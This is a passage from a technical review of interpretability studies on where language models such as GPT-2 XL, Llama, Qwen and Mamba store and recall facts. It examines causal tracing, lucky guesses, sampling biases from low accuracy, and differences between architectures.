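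They then blocked attention to the last token in nine neighboring layers at a time, as Geva and colleagues did. Each percentage below is approximate and shows the largest fall in the answer's probability.

| Case | Middle MLP layers at the last subject token | Late layers at the last prompt token | Fall when blocking the subject | Fall when blocking other earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | No critical role | Decisive | 7% | 50% |
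| Guesswork | No clear peak | Decisive | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristic answers | No clear peak | Not decisive | Little or none | 20% |
| Exact recall | Clear peak | Much smaller effect | 80% | 15–45% |

For exact recall, blocking the subject lowered the probability of the answer more than in the original experiment, where it fell by up to 60%. Attention outputs also produced the answer more often. Blocking the relation lowered the probability more for guesses than for recalled facts. Saynova and colleagues conclude that the original results are mostly valid but seem to average over guesswork and exact recall.

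Nearly all the PRISM templates put the subject first. This could have inflated the 80%, because blocking a prompt's first token lowers the probability whatever that token is. But the generic sentences also begin with their subject, and there the probability fell by only 7%, so the subject's position probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

The 40% figure for guesswork shows that even unstable, wrong guesses, such as GPT-2 XL's guess that Sonar Kollektiv comes from Russia, depend on information from the subject. A large fall when a knockout blocks the subject therefore shows only that the model used the name, which it can do without remembering anything about the subject.

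Saynova and colleagues suggest that the model produces guesses and generic text differently from recalled facts. In their account, late MLP layers raise the probability of the next word at the last token. These layers use both the relation and the subject for guesses, but for generic text they use mainly the preceding words and largely ignore the subject. A strong effect at the last token may therefore indicate that the model isn't recalling a fact.

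The results for heuristic answers are the hardest to explain. If the name Serok Nuvrome suggests Ukraine, blocking attention to the name should make "Ukraine" much less likely. Saynova and colleagues separated answers based on wording from answers based on names. Blocking attention to the subject raised the probability of wording-based answers, as expected if the subject only interferes with them. But it lowered the probability of name-based answers only slightly. Information from the name may have reached the last token indirectly, through the other words. Saynova and colleagues say that the small effects need more analysis.

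In tracing, the last subject token matters more, relative to the last prompt token, when the cue is a name than when it is the wording. But neither the heuristic answers as a whole nor the guesses produced the clear peak that exact recall did. So a guess from a name apparently does not look like recall in a trace, at least when the name is invented.

Saynova and colleagues also trained a small classifier to identify the case from the traces at the first and last subject tokens and the last prompt token. For GPT-2 XL, it was right about 73% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It did worst on guesswork, recognizing 138 of 250 examples, and it mistook 52 of 250 exact-recall prompts for heuristic answers. A trace therefore can't reliably show whether the model remembered a particular fact.

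### A mixed sample with the familiar peak

Saynova and colleagues also traced a mixture of 330 prompts answered by exact recall, 340 by heuristics and 330 by guessing. The average again showed the peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, although two-thirds of the prompts came from categories that don't show this peak clearly on their own.

When Saynova and colleagues normalized the effects to put every prompt on the same scale, the peak was weaker in the mixture. Without normalization, as in the original study, the exact-recall prompts dominated the average. They suggest this may be because the model is usually more confident about those prompts.

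On one reading, removing the guesses strengthened the evidence for Meng and colleagues' hypothesis that middle MLP layers retrieve stored facts. If the hypothesis is right, the peak should be clearest when the model has a fact to retrieve, and it should disappear for generic text. Both predictions held in GPT-2 XL, and the tracing results for the two Llama 2 models support the same conclusions.

The results also show that an average can be inaccurate for most of the prompts behind it. Someone who saw only the mixture's average would conclude that GPT-2 XL uses its middle MLP layers to answer prompts of this kind, but two-thirds of the prompts show no such pattern. The experiment shows that the original results could have come from a similar mixture, and the check of CounterFact makes this plausible, though Saynova and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't prove it.

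These readings are compatible, because Meng and colleagues can be right about how GPT-2 XL recalls a fact even if it didn't recall many of the answers they described.

### How clean the cases are

The filters miss some cues. While collecting heuristic answers, Saynova and colleagues found 1,771 prompts about invented subjects for which GPT-2 XL gave a stable answer but no filter detected a cue. They left these out of the dataset, which kept 8,352 prompts with exactly one kind of cue. The model can't have remembered any of the answers, because the subjects were invented, yet the filters found no cue in about 17% of the prompts in the two groups combined.

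Some of the missed cues are obvious. GPT-2 XL gave philosophy as the field of "Nina Schopenhauer" and anthropology as the field of "Roch Chagnon", probably because it confused them with Arthur Schopenhauer and Napoleon Chagnon. It also connected "Adolphe Trudeau" with Quebec. More than half of the 1,771 prompts were about which place an invented town is the capital of. The name filter works only on people's names, so it can't detect that a town's name sounds, for example, West African.

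The same gap affects exact recall. GPT-2 XL's answer that the musical style Shibuya-kei comes from Japan counts as recall, but the model could have guessed it from the name, which looks Japanese and includes Shibuya, a district of Tokyo. Requiring the subject to be popular makes memorization more likely but doesn't rule out a guess. Saynova and colleagues accept that some problematic examples probably remain.

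The 1,322 exact-recall prompts also cover only 191 facts, each in about seven wordings. Tracing a thousand of these prompts therefore provides less evidence than tracing a thousand separate facts.

The cases also differ in confidence. The main tracing results use the prompts with the highest answer probabilities in each case. When Saynova and colleagues instead used the prompts with the lowest probabilities, the last prompt token had larger effects. They say this could mean their test of confidence needs improvement, or that the model behaves differently when its probabilities are low. Some of the contrast between recall and guesswork may therefore reflect how probable the answer is.

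A more serious problem is that the cases differ in their subjects as well as in how the model answers. The exact recall cases use popular subjects, the guesswork cases use obscure ones, and the heuristic cases use subjects that don't exist. The middle MLP layers might respond strongly to any familiar name, whether or not they supply the requested fact, which would produce the same contrast between the cases.

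A better test would compare different answers about equally famous subjects. It could start with the 338 CounterFact prompts that have a popular subject and a detected cue. If their traces show the same peak as the 478 prompts without a cue, the peak may depend on the subject's fame, or the model may have remembered those facts despite the cue. If their traces lack the peak, the peak in the other 478 would be much harder to attribute to familiarity with the name.

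### Memorized phrases and false memories

GPT-2 XL can also be right because it has memorized a string of words. It completes "From Wikipedia, the free" with "encyclopedia" and ".co." with "uk", which takes no knowledge of a subject. Informal causal traces of about 40 prompts suggest that it processes such strings in earlier layers than facts. Information from the noisy token reached the last token around layers 7 to 13 for strings like web addresses, around layers 15 to 22 for stock phrases in plain English, and around layers 25 to 35 for facts, such as the capital of Wales. The stock phrases are easier for the model to predict, so the difference may partly reflect its confidence.

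A few traces of false statements that the model had made up looked much like traces of true facts. This observation is informal, so it is weak evidence. PRISM's exact recall case requires a correct answer, so a stable false answer about a famous person fits none of its four cases. But if GPT-2 XL learned a wrong birthplace from a web page, it might retrieve it in the same way as a right one. Selecting prompts by correct answers would then exclude some retrieved answers and include many guesses.

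## How does low accuracy distort a localization result?

When a model knows few facts, lucky guesses make up a larger share of its correct answers. Low accuracy also affects which facts a study covers, which prompts dominate the averages, and how precisely researchers can measure an effect. So even if the tracing was sound, a claim about where GPT-2 XL stores facts could be wrong, or true of fewer facts than it seems. The numbers in the calculations below are invented unless a source is cited.

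### Lucky answers

Suppose a model recalls a share k of the facts in a test and guesses the rest, and each guess is right with probability g. Then guesses make up this share of its correct answers:

guess share = (1 − k)g / (k + (1 − k)g)

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 facts, recalls 10% of them (k = 0.1), and guesses correctly on 10% of the rest (g = 0.1). It gets 100 answers right from memory and 90 by guessing, so 47% of its correct answers are guesses. If it recalls 60% of the facts instead, it gets 600 right from memory and 40 by guessing, and the share of guesses falls to 6%.

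| Facts recalled (k) | Guess share, g = 0.05 | Guess share, g = 0.1 | Guess share, g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 66% | 85% |
| 10% | 31% | 47% | 73% |
| 30% | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| 60% | 3% | 6% | 17% |

Researchers can't observe k, the share of facts a model knows, but they can observe its accuracy, a = k + (1 − k)g, where g is the chance that a guess is right. The share of correct answers that are guesses is then g(1 − a) / (a(1 − g)). On BEAR, GPT-2 XL scored 26.2% and Llama 2 13B scored 66.9%, with chance at 4.7%. If guesses did no better than chance, they would make up 14% of GPT-2 XL's correct answers and 2% of Llama's. If cues made guesses right 10% of the time, the shares would be 31% and 5%.

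The formula treats every correct answer as either recalled or guessed, although a model may know a fact that it could also have guessed. It also uses one value of g for all facts, but g varies a lot and is close to 1 when the prompt's wording gives the answer away.

Guesses can also create a false difference between models. Suppose that in two models, restoring the middle MLP layers recovers 50% of the lost probability for recalled facts and 10% for guesses. If one model's sample is 47% guesses and the other's is 6%, the average recovery is 31% in the first and 48% in the second. A researcher might conclude that the second model relies more on its middle layers, when the two differ only in how often they guess.

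### Which facts remain

Keeping only correct answers also changes which facts a study covers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested LLaMA-3-8B on 12,293 facts from Wikidata and grouped the subjects by their Wikipedia page views. The model correctly recalled 5% of the facts in the least popular group and 52% in the most popular. If those two groups were the same size, 91% of their correct answers would come from the most popular group.

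Harder relations become underrepresented in the same way. Suppose a test covers ten relations with 100 facts each, and a weak model gets 60% right in two of them and 5% in the other eight. Of its 160 correct answers, 75% come from the two easy relations. A stronger model that scores 90% on the two easy relations and 60% on the rest gives 660 correct answers, only 27% of them from the easy relations. An average over the weak model's correct answers therefore mostly reflects two relations.

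Keeping only the facts a model gets right can also hide evidence that it is guessing. Suppose a model answers "English" whenever a prompt asks for a person's native language. If 40 of the 100 people in the test are native English speakers, the model gets 40 facts right. The researcher keeps those and discards the 60 wrong answers, which would have shown that the model gives the same answer for everyone.

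Selecting prompts for a weak model can also affect results for stronger models. When Meng and colleagues traced GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, they reused the prompts they had selected for GPT-2 XL and dropped those where the larger model would have predicted a different word. This makes the comparison fairer by keeping the facts and wording nearly constant. But they therefore tested the larger models only on facts that GPT-2 XL could complete, including any that all three models could guess. The similarity between the three models' traces is thus weak evidence about facts that only the larger models know.

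### How a minority can produce the peak

Without normalization, confident prompts count for more in the average. The example below, with three groups of prompts, shows how far this can go.

| Group | Share of sample | Clean run | With noise | One state restored | Gain in points | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled facts | 20% | 80% | 10% | 50% | 40 | 57% |
| Guesses from a cue | 40% | 15% | 8% | 9% | 1 | 14% |
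| Other guesses | 40% | 6% | 4% | 4.5% | 0.5 | 25% |
| Average | – | 24.4% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 8.6 | 27% |

Recalled facts make up a fifth of this sample but produce 93% of the average gain. The averages are close to the published ones for GPT-2 XL, which were 27.0% in the clean run, 8.47% with noise and about 17.2% with the best single state restored. A sample in which four out of five answers are guesses could therefore give results like those of Meng and colleagues, though this doesn't show that their sample was like this.

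Meng and colleagues also report 95% confidence intervals, which show that the peak is statistically significant. The peak is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which 1,000 prompts were drawn, but a peak can be significant even if it comes from only a fifth of the prompts.

Another of their results does not establish that most prompts follow the pattern, although it seems to. In an individual text, they typically found some run of ten MLP layers that nearly restored the original probability. The best run raised the probability to 23.6% on average, which recovers 82% of the loss. This is again an average of probabilities, and the recalled facts alone could produce a similar figure. In the example, fully restoring those facts and leaving the guesses as they are in the table would recover 83% of the average loss. The best run could also be at a different layer and token in each text, and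 picking the best of many measurements favors high values.

A more informative result would be the share of prompts where restoring the middle MLP layers at the last subject token recovers, say, more than half of the lost probability. In the example, that share would be 20%.

### Low probabilities

Even without guesses, weak knowledge makes effects harder to measure, because the model gives its correct answers low probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to an answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Adding 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so a probability of 0.1% rises to 0.7%, while one of 10% rises to 45%. The same contribution can therefore look negligible for one fact and decisive for another.

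This can also make a gradual process look as if it happens at one layer. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example from GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". A modest increase in the logit difference around layer 17 made the probability of the correct answer jump. The answer's rank had already jumped around layer 15, when its logit overtook those of the last few competitors. A researcher would therefore emphasize layer 15 when using rank but layer 17 when using probability.

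Low probabilities can also hide components that work against the correct answer. When Zhang and Nanda studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, measuring probability failed to detect an attention head that harms performance. After they swapped the names, the correct name had an average probability of 3%, so no component could lower that average by more than 3 points. The logit difference did reveal the head because it can fall below zero.

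Saynova and colleagues normalized by dividing by the total effect, which changes what the average describes. In the three-group example, the restored state recovers 49% of the total loss in probability, but only 27% of the loss for an average prompt. They suggest comparing the two kinds of average, because a large difference can show that a sample mixes different cases.

However, dividing by a small total effect magnifies errors. If random noise shifts a measured indirect effect by 1 percentage point, the normalized effect changes by 0.02 when the total effect is 50 points, but by 0.5 when it is 2 points. Saynova and colleagues got some values above 1 or below −1, mostly for low-probability answers, so they capped the results at those limits. The cap stops a few prompts from dominating the average, but it can also bias it. If the true normalized effect is 0.9 and errors produce measurements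 of 1.9 and −0.1, their average is still 0.9, but capping 1.9 at 1 lowers the average to 0.45.

The formula also gives odd results when noise makes the answer more likely. Suppose noise raises the answer's probability from 4% to 6%, and restoring a state brings it back to 4%. The restoration completely undoes the effect of the noise, but its normalized effect is −1 because the formula uses the absolute value of the total effect. Such prompts lower the average at the states where restoration works best.

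Saynova and colleagues plot the average raw effects for GPT-2 XL. These stay below about 1 percentage point for the group of prompts with the lowest probabilities, while the plot's scale runs to 15 points for the main sample, which has the highest probabilities. Normalized results for low-probability prompts therefore depend on very small differences, so the larger effects at the last prompt token should be interpreted with some caution.

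Zhang and Nanda instead normalize the logit difference:

(LD_restored − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

The logit difference avoids the distortion that comes from converting logits to probabilities, but it requires a specific wrong answer for comparison. Heimersheim and Nanda, who generally prefer this metric, warn that it can rise when a patch only damages the model. A corrupted run often gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, so any damage that narrows the gap looks like an improvement. The denominator can still be small if the right answer's logit was only slightly higher in the clean run.

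### When correct answers are enough

A defender of these studies could reply that a mechanism can be real even if a model uses it for few facts. Doctors study a rare disease by examining the patients who have it, even though most people don't. Similarly, researchers who want to learn how GPT-2 XL recalls facts have to look at facts it recalls, so they have good reason to leave out its wrong answers.

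This is a good argument if nearly all the selected answers come from recall and the conclusion covers only facts like those in the sample. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, results from activation patching (replacing activations with ones from another run, as causal tracing does) never apply beyond the kind of prompts tested. Results from Saynova and colleagues also support the argument. When they selected more strictly for recall, the peak in the middle MLP layers became clearer, so GPT-2 XL's weakness had not produced the peak.

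The argument fails if many of the model's correct answers don't come from recall. It also doesn't show how much a model relies on a mechanism. If the middle layers retrieve 200 facts out of 10,000, GPT-2 XL may be able to recall facts this way, but it doesn't generally answer factual questions this way.

Researchers also can't tell from correct answers alone whether a mechanism is specific to recall, because the middle layers may respond to any familiar name. To test this, they need cases where the model recognizes the subject but doesn't recall the fact, and the model answers many of those incorrectly.

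### What happens when the model is wrong

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, studied wrong answers to prompts from ParaRel. They took each model's most probable capitalized token as its answer, and left out prompts with no such token among the model's top 50 predictions because the answers would have had negligible probabilities. The study therefore excludes some of the least confident cases.

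To find out where recall had failed, they applied the logit lens to MLP outputs at the last subject token. If the true answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved it but failed to select it, and called this an extraction failure. They called the other failures enrichment failures.

| Model | Accuracy | Enrichment failures (share of errors) | Extraction failures (share of errors) |
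|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Pythia and GPT-J are about equally inaccurate but seem to fail in different ways. Researchers therefore can't determine from accuracy alone whether a model lacks facts or fails to select them.

However, the 1% rule is lenient. If the true answer's rank were random and independent in each of 32 layers, it would pass more than a quarter of the time. Real layers aren't independent, but a country's name could also rank highly for almost any place, even if the model hadn't stored that place's location. Some extraction failures may therefore involve facts the model never learned.

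Yu and colleagues then adapted causal tracing to wrong answers. They added noise to the subject and kept the noise samples that moved the model toward the true answer. They then swapped individual outputs between the noisy and original runs to find which contributed to the error. MLPs in the lower layers mattered most for enrichment failures, and attention in the upper layers mattered most for extraction failures.

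These are broadly the components that other studies link to correct recall, but the noisy run is a questionable reference for the correct answer. Noise can't add a fact the model lacks, so a model that moves toward the right answer only when noise corrupts the subject may be falling back on a common answer. The published cutoff also allows the wrong answer to remain up to 2.7 times as probable as the true one. The method may therefore show what pushed the model toward a particular mistake, but not where it would have retrieved the fact.

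Cheang and colleagues separated wrong answers by how much they depend on the subject. In what they call an associated hallucination, a model may output "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace because it associates him with the city, where he lived and worked. In an unassociated hallucination, it may output "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom it has no information.

They sorted the errors by blocking attention to the subject and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. LLaMA-3-8B produced 1,406 associated errors, 7,381 unassociated errors and 3,506 correct answers.

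Associated errors depended on nearly the same layers and tokens as correct answers, while unassociated errors depended much less on the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that part of this result follows from the sorting. But they found the same similarity when they corrupted hidden states at the subject and at the last token, which they had not used for sorting. The subject's vectors were also nearly the same length for associated errors and correct answers, but about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors. Results for Mistral 7B were similar.

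This is much stronger evidence than the few informal traces in which GPT-2 XL's false statements looked like true ones. It suggests that a trace can show that a model is using an association with the subject, but cannot show whether that association is the requested fact. Methods for detecting errors from internal states had the same difficulty in LLaMA-3-8B. They scored about 0.86 to 0.93 at separating unassociated errors from correct answers, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors.

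Cheang and colleagues didn't sort the correct answers in the same way, so their comparison group may include lucky guesses. The cutoff was that group's average, so some correct answers must have depended less on the subject than the cutoff required. If those answers had been wrong, they would have counted as unassociated under the same test.

Other work finds differences between correct and incorrect recall. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, still involve retrieval activity, but with weaker coupling between some of the modules that retrieve facts. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds a slightly different pattern across layers when a model recalls the wrong fact. These differences are compatible with the similarity Cheang and colleagues found, since two processes can use the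 same layers even if those layers interact differently.

Neither Yu and colleagues nor Cheang and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL. Saynova and colleagues traced some of its wrong answers in their guesswork category, but only for obscure subjects, so it is still unclear whether GPT-2 XL's middle layers matter as much when it is wrong about someone famous.

### What controls can remove

No single control removes every distortion, because each leaves some kind of guess or difference between subjects in place.

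| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Require the same answer to paraphrases | Guesses that change with the wording | Stable guesses from names or common answers |
| Trace invented subjects for comparison | Memory of the subject | The difference between familiar and unfamiliar names |
| Match subjects by popularity | Most differences in fame | Differences in relation, wording and confidence |
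| Trace wrong answers for comparison | Effects common to right and wrong answers | Wrong answers that the model retrieved from memory |
| Test the same facts in several models | Differences in the choice of facts | Differences in how often each model guesses |

How much paraphrases help depends on how the model guesses. With k = 0.1 and g = 0.1, guesses make up 47% of correct answers to one prompt. If the model must also answer a paraphrase correctly and its guesses are independent, the share falls to 8%. But if half of its correct guesses come from a cue in the name and never change, the share falls only to 33%. More paraphrases would remove nearly all the random guesses but none of those based on names.

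Invented subjects can help researchers test whether a model is consistently guessing from names. Suppose a researcher makes up 100 Italian-sounding names and the model predicts "Italian" for 70 of them. This suggests that the names alone would produce that answer about 70% of the time. If the model predicts "Italian" for 75% of real Italians with similar names, its correct answers are weak evidence of memory. If it does so for 98%, memory probably contributes to many of the correct answers.

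The most useful comparison for localization would be between correct and wrong answers about equally popular subjects. LLaMA-3-8B makes enough errors for this: Cheang and colleagues found 14% associated and 34% unassociated errors even in the most popular group. If the middle layers retrieve the requested fact, they should have larger effects for correct answers than for unassociated errors. If they only process familiar names, the effects should be similar. The researcher would also have to match the answers' probabilities, because a difference in the model's confidence could otherwise produce the difference in effects.

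Testing the same facts in several models is most informative when the sample includes facts that only some of the models know. Comparisons across architectures, such as *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), could use a strong model's correct answers to find facts that a weaker model gets wrong. Keeping only the facts that every model gets right would limit the sample to facts the weakest model knows.

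### Choosing a model that can do the task

Another approach is to choose a model because it performs the task well. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies how a language model chooses the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. It uses Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, because smaller models in the same family could not do the task.

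Three model sizes were tested on MMLU, a collection of about 16,000 questions on subjects from high school biology to accounting. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Model size | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Under the guess formula with g = 0.25, about 95% of the 7-billion-parameter model's correct letters would be lucky guesses, compared with 16% for the largest model. If a researcher kept only the smaller model's correct answers, the sample would have perfect accuracy, but very few of the answers would come from the skill.

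Lieberum and colleagues also limited their study to six topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well, assuming this would make the mechanism easier to find. They identified 45 attention heads and MLP layers, out of 5,200, that accounted for 80% of the direct contributions in favor of the correct answer's letter. But their explanation of the most important heads worked only partly when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, so using a capable model doesn't guarantee a general result. They didn't study how Chinchilla retrieves the knowledge it needs, so their work is useful here as a way to choose a model, not as evidence about factual recall.

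Researchers could apply the same rule to relations in GPT-2 XL by finding those on which the model is accurate, then tracing all the facts in them, including the ones it gets wrong. At 80% accuracy and g = 0.1, guesses would make up only 3% of the correct answers. Researchers would also need to check that accuracy falls sharply when they hide the subject, because high accuracy can come from a single common answer, like "Antarctica" in LAMA.

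## Do models that know more facts recall them the same way?

To check whether GPT-2 XL's limited knowledge shaped the results, researchers can repeat the experiments on models that know more facts. Some studies compare separate models, which usually differ in design and training data as well as in knowledge. Others follow one model through training, so its design stays fixed while it learns more facts.

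The last token of the subject's name matters in every family of models that these studies traced. The results differ on which components matter at that token, and a model's family seems to predict this better than how much the model knows.

### Larger models on GPT-2 XL's prompts

Meng and colleagues repeated their traces on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion and 44 layers. They adjusted the noise to match the size of each model's embeddings. In both models, restoring states at the last subject token again had a large effect, and MLP layers played a large role there. Attention dominated at the last token of the prompt.

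However, attention in the first few layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-NeoX, the attention layers with strong effects also came earlier in the network. Restoring a state before the end of the name made GPT-NeoX less likely to give the correct answer, but had little effect in the GPT-2 models.

Meng and colleagues offer two explanations for the early attention. Attention weights may store more of the facts in these models, or a model with fewer layers may have to gather the parts of a name in just one or two layers. The second explanation is plausible for GPT-J but less so for GPT-NeoX, which has only four fewer layers than GPT-2 XL.

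This comparison covers only facts that GPT-2 XL could complete, because Meng and colleagues reused the GPT-2 XL prompts and kept those that the larger model, GPT-J, also completed correctly. Suppose GPT-2 XL completes 100 of 1,000 facts correctly and GPT-J completes 300, including 90 of GPT-2 XL's 100. The comparison would use those 90 and leave out the 210 that only GPT-J gets right. It can therefore show whether a larger model processes the same facts differently, but not how GPT-J recalls facts that GPT-2 XL can't complete.

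Selecting facts separately for each model avoids this problem. Saynova and colleagues did so for Llama 2 7B and 13B and reached the same conclusions about recalled facts as they had for GPT-2 XL.

### Early attention in Qwen

Choe, Cho and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They tested 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using samples of 100 CounterFact prompts with correct predictions. They focused on the last subject token and compared attention with MLP layers in three ways:

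- In the restoration test, they used ordinary causal tracing on the outputs of attention and MLP layers.
- In the severing test, which they took from Meng and colleagues, they measured how much of a restored state's effect disappeared when a chosen attention or MLP layer kept its corrupted output.
- In the knockout test, they set the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, then counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject.

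In the restoration test, early MLP layers had large effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on it, early attention layers also had large effects. ("Early" is a loose term here. For the severing test, Choe and colleagues initially chose layers 0 to 15, while Meng and colleagues describe layer 15 of GPT-2 XL as a middle layer.)

The severing test gave a different result. For each model, Choe and colleagues severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated:

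| Model | Effect lost after severing attention | Effect lost after severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL, and MLP layers matter far more than attention in every model. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer is blocked. The choice of which layer's state to restore may also contribute to the low estimate. In the two Qwen-based models, the attention effects were concentrated in the fourth layer. A state restored from a higher layer already contains what the fourth layer added, so severing that layer would change nothing.

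They therefore relied on the knockout test, in which removing early attention outputs from Qwen and DeepSeek greatly reduced the number of related tokens. This test differs from severing in both the intervention and the outcome measured. A token counts as related if its meaning is close enough to that of a word in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. A separate language model scores the similarity, with a cutoff of 0.7, so "computer" counts as a match for "laptop" (0.71) but "movie" does not count as a match for "cinema" (0.68). Like the attributes rate used by Geva and colleagues, the measure counts associations with the subject, whether or not the model can still give the requested answer.

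Choe and colleagues' evidence suggests that early attention contributes to recall in Qwen in addition to the MLP layers. Severing MLPs removed 83.6% of the effect, and restoration in the wider Qwen family showed contributions from both. The evidence supports this claim better than their stronger conclusion that recall in Qwen is concentrated in attention rather than in MLP layers.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* independently supports this weaker claim. It traced four models, including Qwen and Dream. Dream started from Qwen's weights but generates text by filling in masked words. In all four models, the main early site was in the MLP layers at the last subject token. Qwen and Dream also had a secondary effect from early attention. Knocking out MLP layers and using a separate gradient-based method both pointed to the same early site.

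### Exceptions within families

Two of the 17 models are especially hard to fit into a simple division between families. GPT-2 large showed a clear contribution from early attention in the restoration test, although it has the same basic design and training text as GPT-2 XL. In Llama 3.2 3B, restoring attention at the last subject token had no clear effect, but knocking out early attention greatly reduced the number of related tokens. For that model, the two tests support opposite conclusions about where recall happens. Choe and colleagues also got inconsistent results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

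The number of layers doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and GPT-2 medium has 24, but neither showed a clear effect from attention at the last subject token. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, the same number as GPT-2 XL, and Choe and colleagues place its recall in early attention. This counts against Meng and colleagues' suggestion that shallow models use more early attention because they have fewer layers in which to gather a name.

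Choe and colleagues also tested whether early attention in Qwen was only joining the tokens of a name. They built 100 prompts with one-token subjects, so there was nothing to join. Qwen's early attention still had a larger effect than GPT-2's, so joining the name can't be the whole explanation. In all the models tested this way, the token immediately after the subject mattered more than it had with longer names.

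They compared several design features as well, and concluded that no single one explains the difference:

| Model | Width of MLP | Total attention heads | Vocabulary | Where Choe and colleagues place recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1,200 | 50,257 | Early MLP |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 512 | 128,256 | Early MLP |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 1,024 | 128,256 | Early MLP |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8,960 | 336 | 151,936 | Early attention |
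| Qwen 2.5 14B | 13,824 | 1,920 | 152,064 | Early attention |

Vocabulary size is the only property in the table that divides the models into the same two groups, with the Qwen models having the largest vocabularies. But Llama follows GPT-2's pattern even though its vocabulary is much closer in size to Qwen's, so Choe and colleagues doubt that vocabulary size alone is the cause. Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, can't explain the difference between Llama and Qwen, because all the Llama and Qwen models in the table use it.

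The DeepSeek models are existing Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further, and they mostly kept the pattern of the models they started from. So the cause of the difference was probably already present after the original training. It could be a combination of design features, the training text or some detail of how the developers trained the model.

The number of facts a model knows may also affect how it recalls them, but the results don't fit a simple version of this explanation well. Llama 3.1 8B is much newer and larger than GPT-2 XL and very probably knows more facts, yet both rely on early MLP layers. Qwen 2.5 1.5B is about the same size as GPT-2 XL but recalls facts differently. Choe and colleagues did not match the models by the number of facts they know, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of knowledge.

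### Recall in a model without attention or MLPs

Mamba-2.8b is a more extreme change in design, since it has neither attention nor MLP layers. Each of its blocks has a part that brings in information from earlier tokens, a gate that controls how much of this information passes, and a matrix that writes the result to the residual stream. Sharma and colleagues found the same early and late sites as in transformers but could not match the early site to one kind of component.

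Restoring the output of the part that carries information between tokens had a strong effect only at the late site, as with attention in GPT-2 XL. No component tested had a strong effect only at the early site, which would have matched the role of the MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak. Severing the block's full output had the largest effect at both sites.

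Sharma and colleagues also used ROME on 2,000 CounterFact records. They could insert new facts by editing any of three matrices in a range of early and middle layers, and editing the output matrix worked best. For two of the matrices, including the output matrix, edits after about layer 43 generalized poorly to paraphrases. The subject's position stops mattering in the traces around the same layer, so the information has probably moved to other positions by then.

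Using 700 facts from six relations, they traced how information moves between tokens by replacing what a token passes on with an average value, in ten layers at a time. Blocking the words that express the relation reduced the answer's probability by up to 50%, mainly in early and middle layers. Blocking the subject had large effects in the earliest layers, where the model combines the parts of a name, and again around layers 43 to 48. Information about the relation therefore seems to move through the network before information about the subject, as Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. The evidence is less precise for Mamba, because this method cuts a token off from all later tokens instead of only the last one.

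The models are also similar in how well a linear map can decode an answer from the subject's state. With one map per relation, the map gave the same answer as the model for more than half of a relation's facts in 10 of 26 relations for Mamba and 11 of 26 for Pythia-2.8b. The maps worked poorly for relations with many possible answers.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that reading from left to right produces the early site. A model can first recognize the whole subject at the end of its name, and recognizing it there helps the model predict what comes next. If they are right, the early site should appear in any model that predicts text in this order, whether it knows many facts or few. The site would then be weaker evidence that the model has stored a particular fact.

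### Different wordings, different neurons

In *Knowledge Localization* (2024), Chen, Cao and colleagues compared GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on ParaRel. They looked at individual MLP neurons, rather than whole layers as in the comparisons so far, to see whether a model uses the same neurons when the wording of a question changes.

To find the neurons behind an answer, one of their methods raises a neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value and adds up the effect on the answer's probability. Neurons with high scores are called knowledge neurons. For each fact, Chen and colleagues found the knowledge neurons for several wordings and calculated a consistency score:

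CS = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

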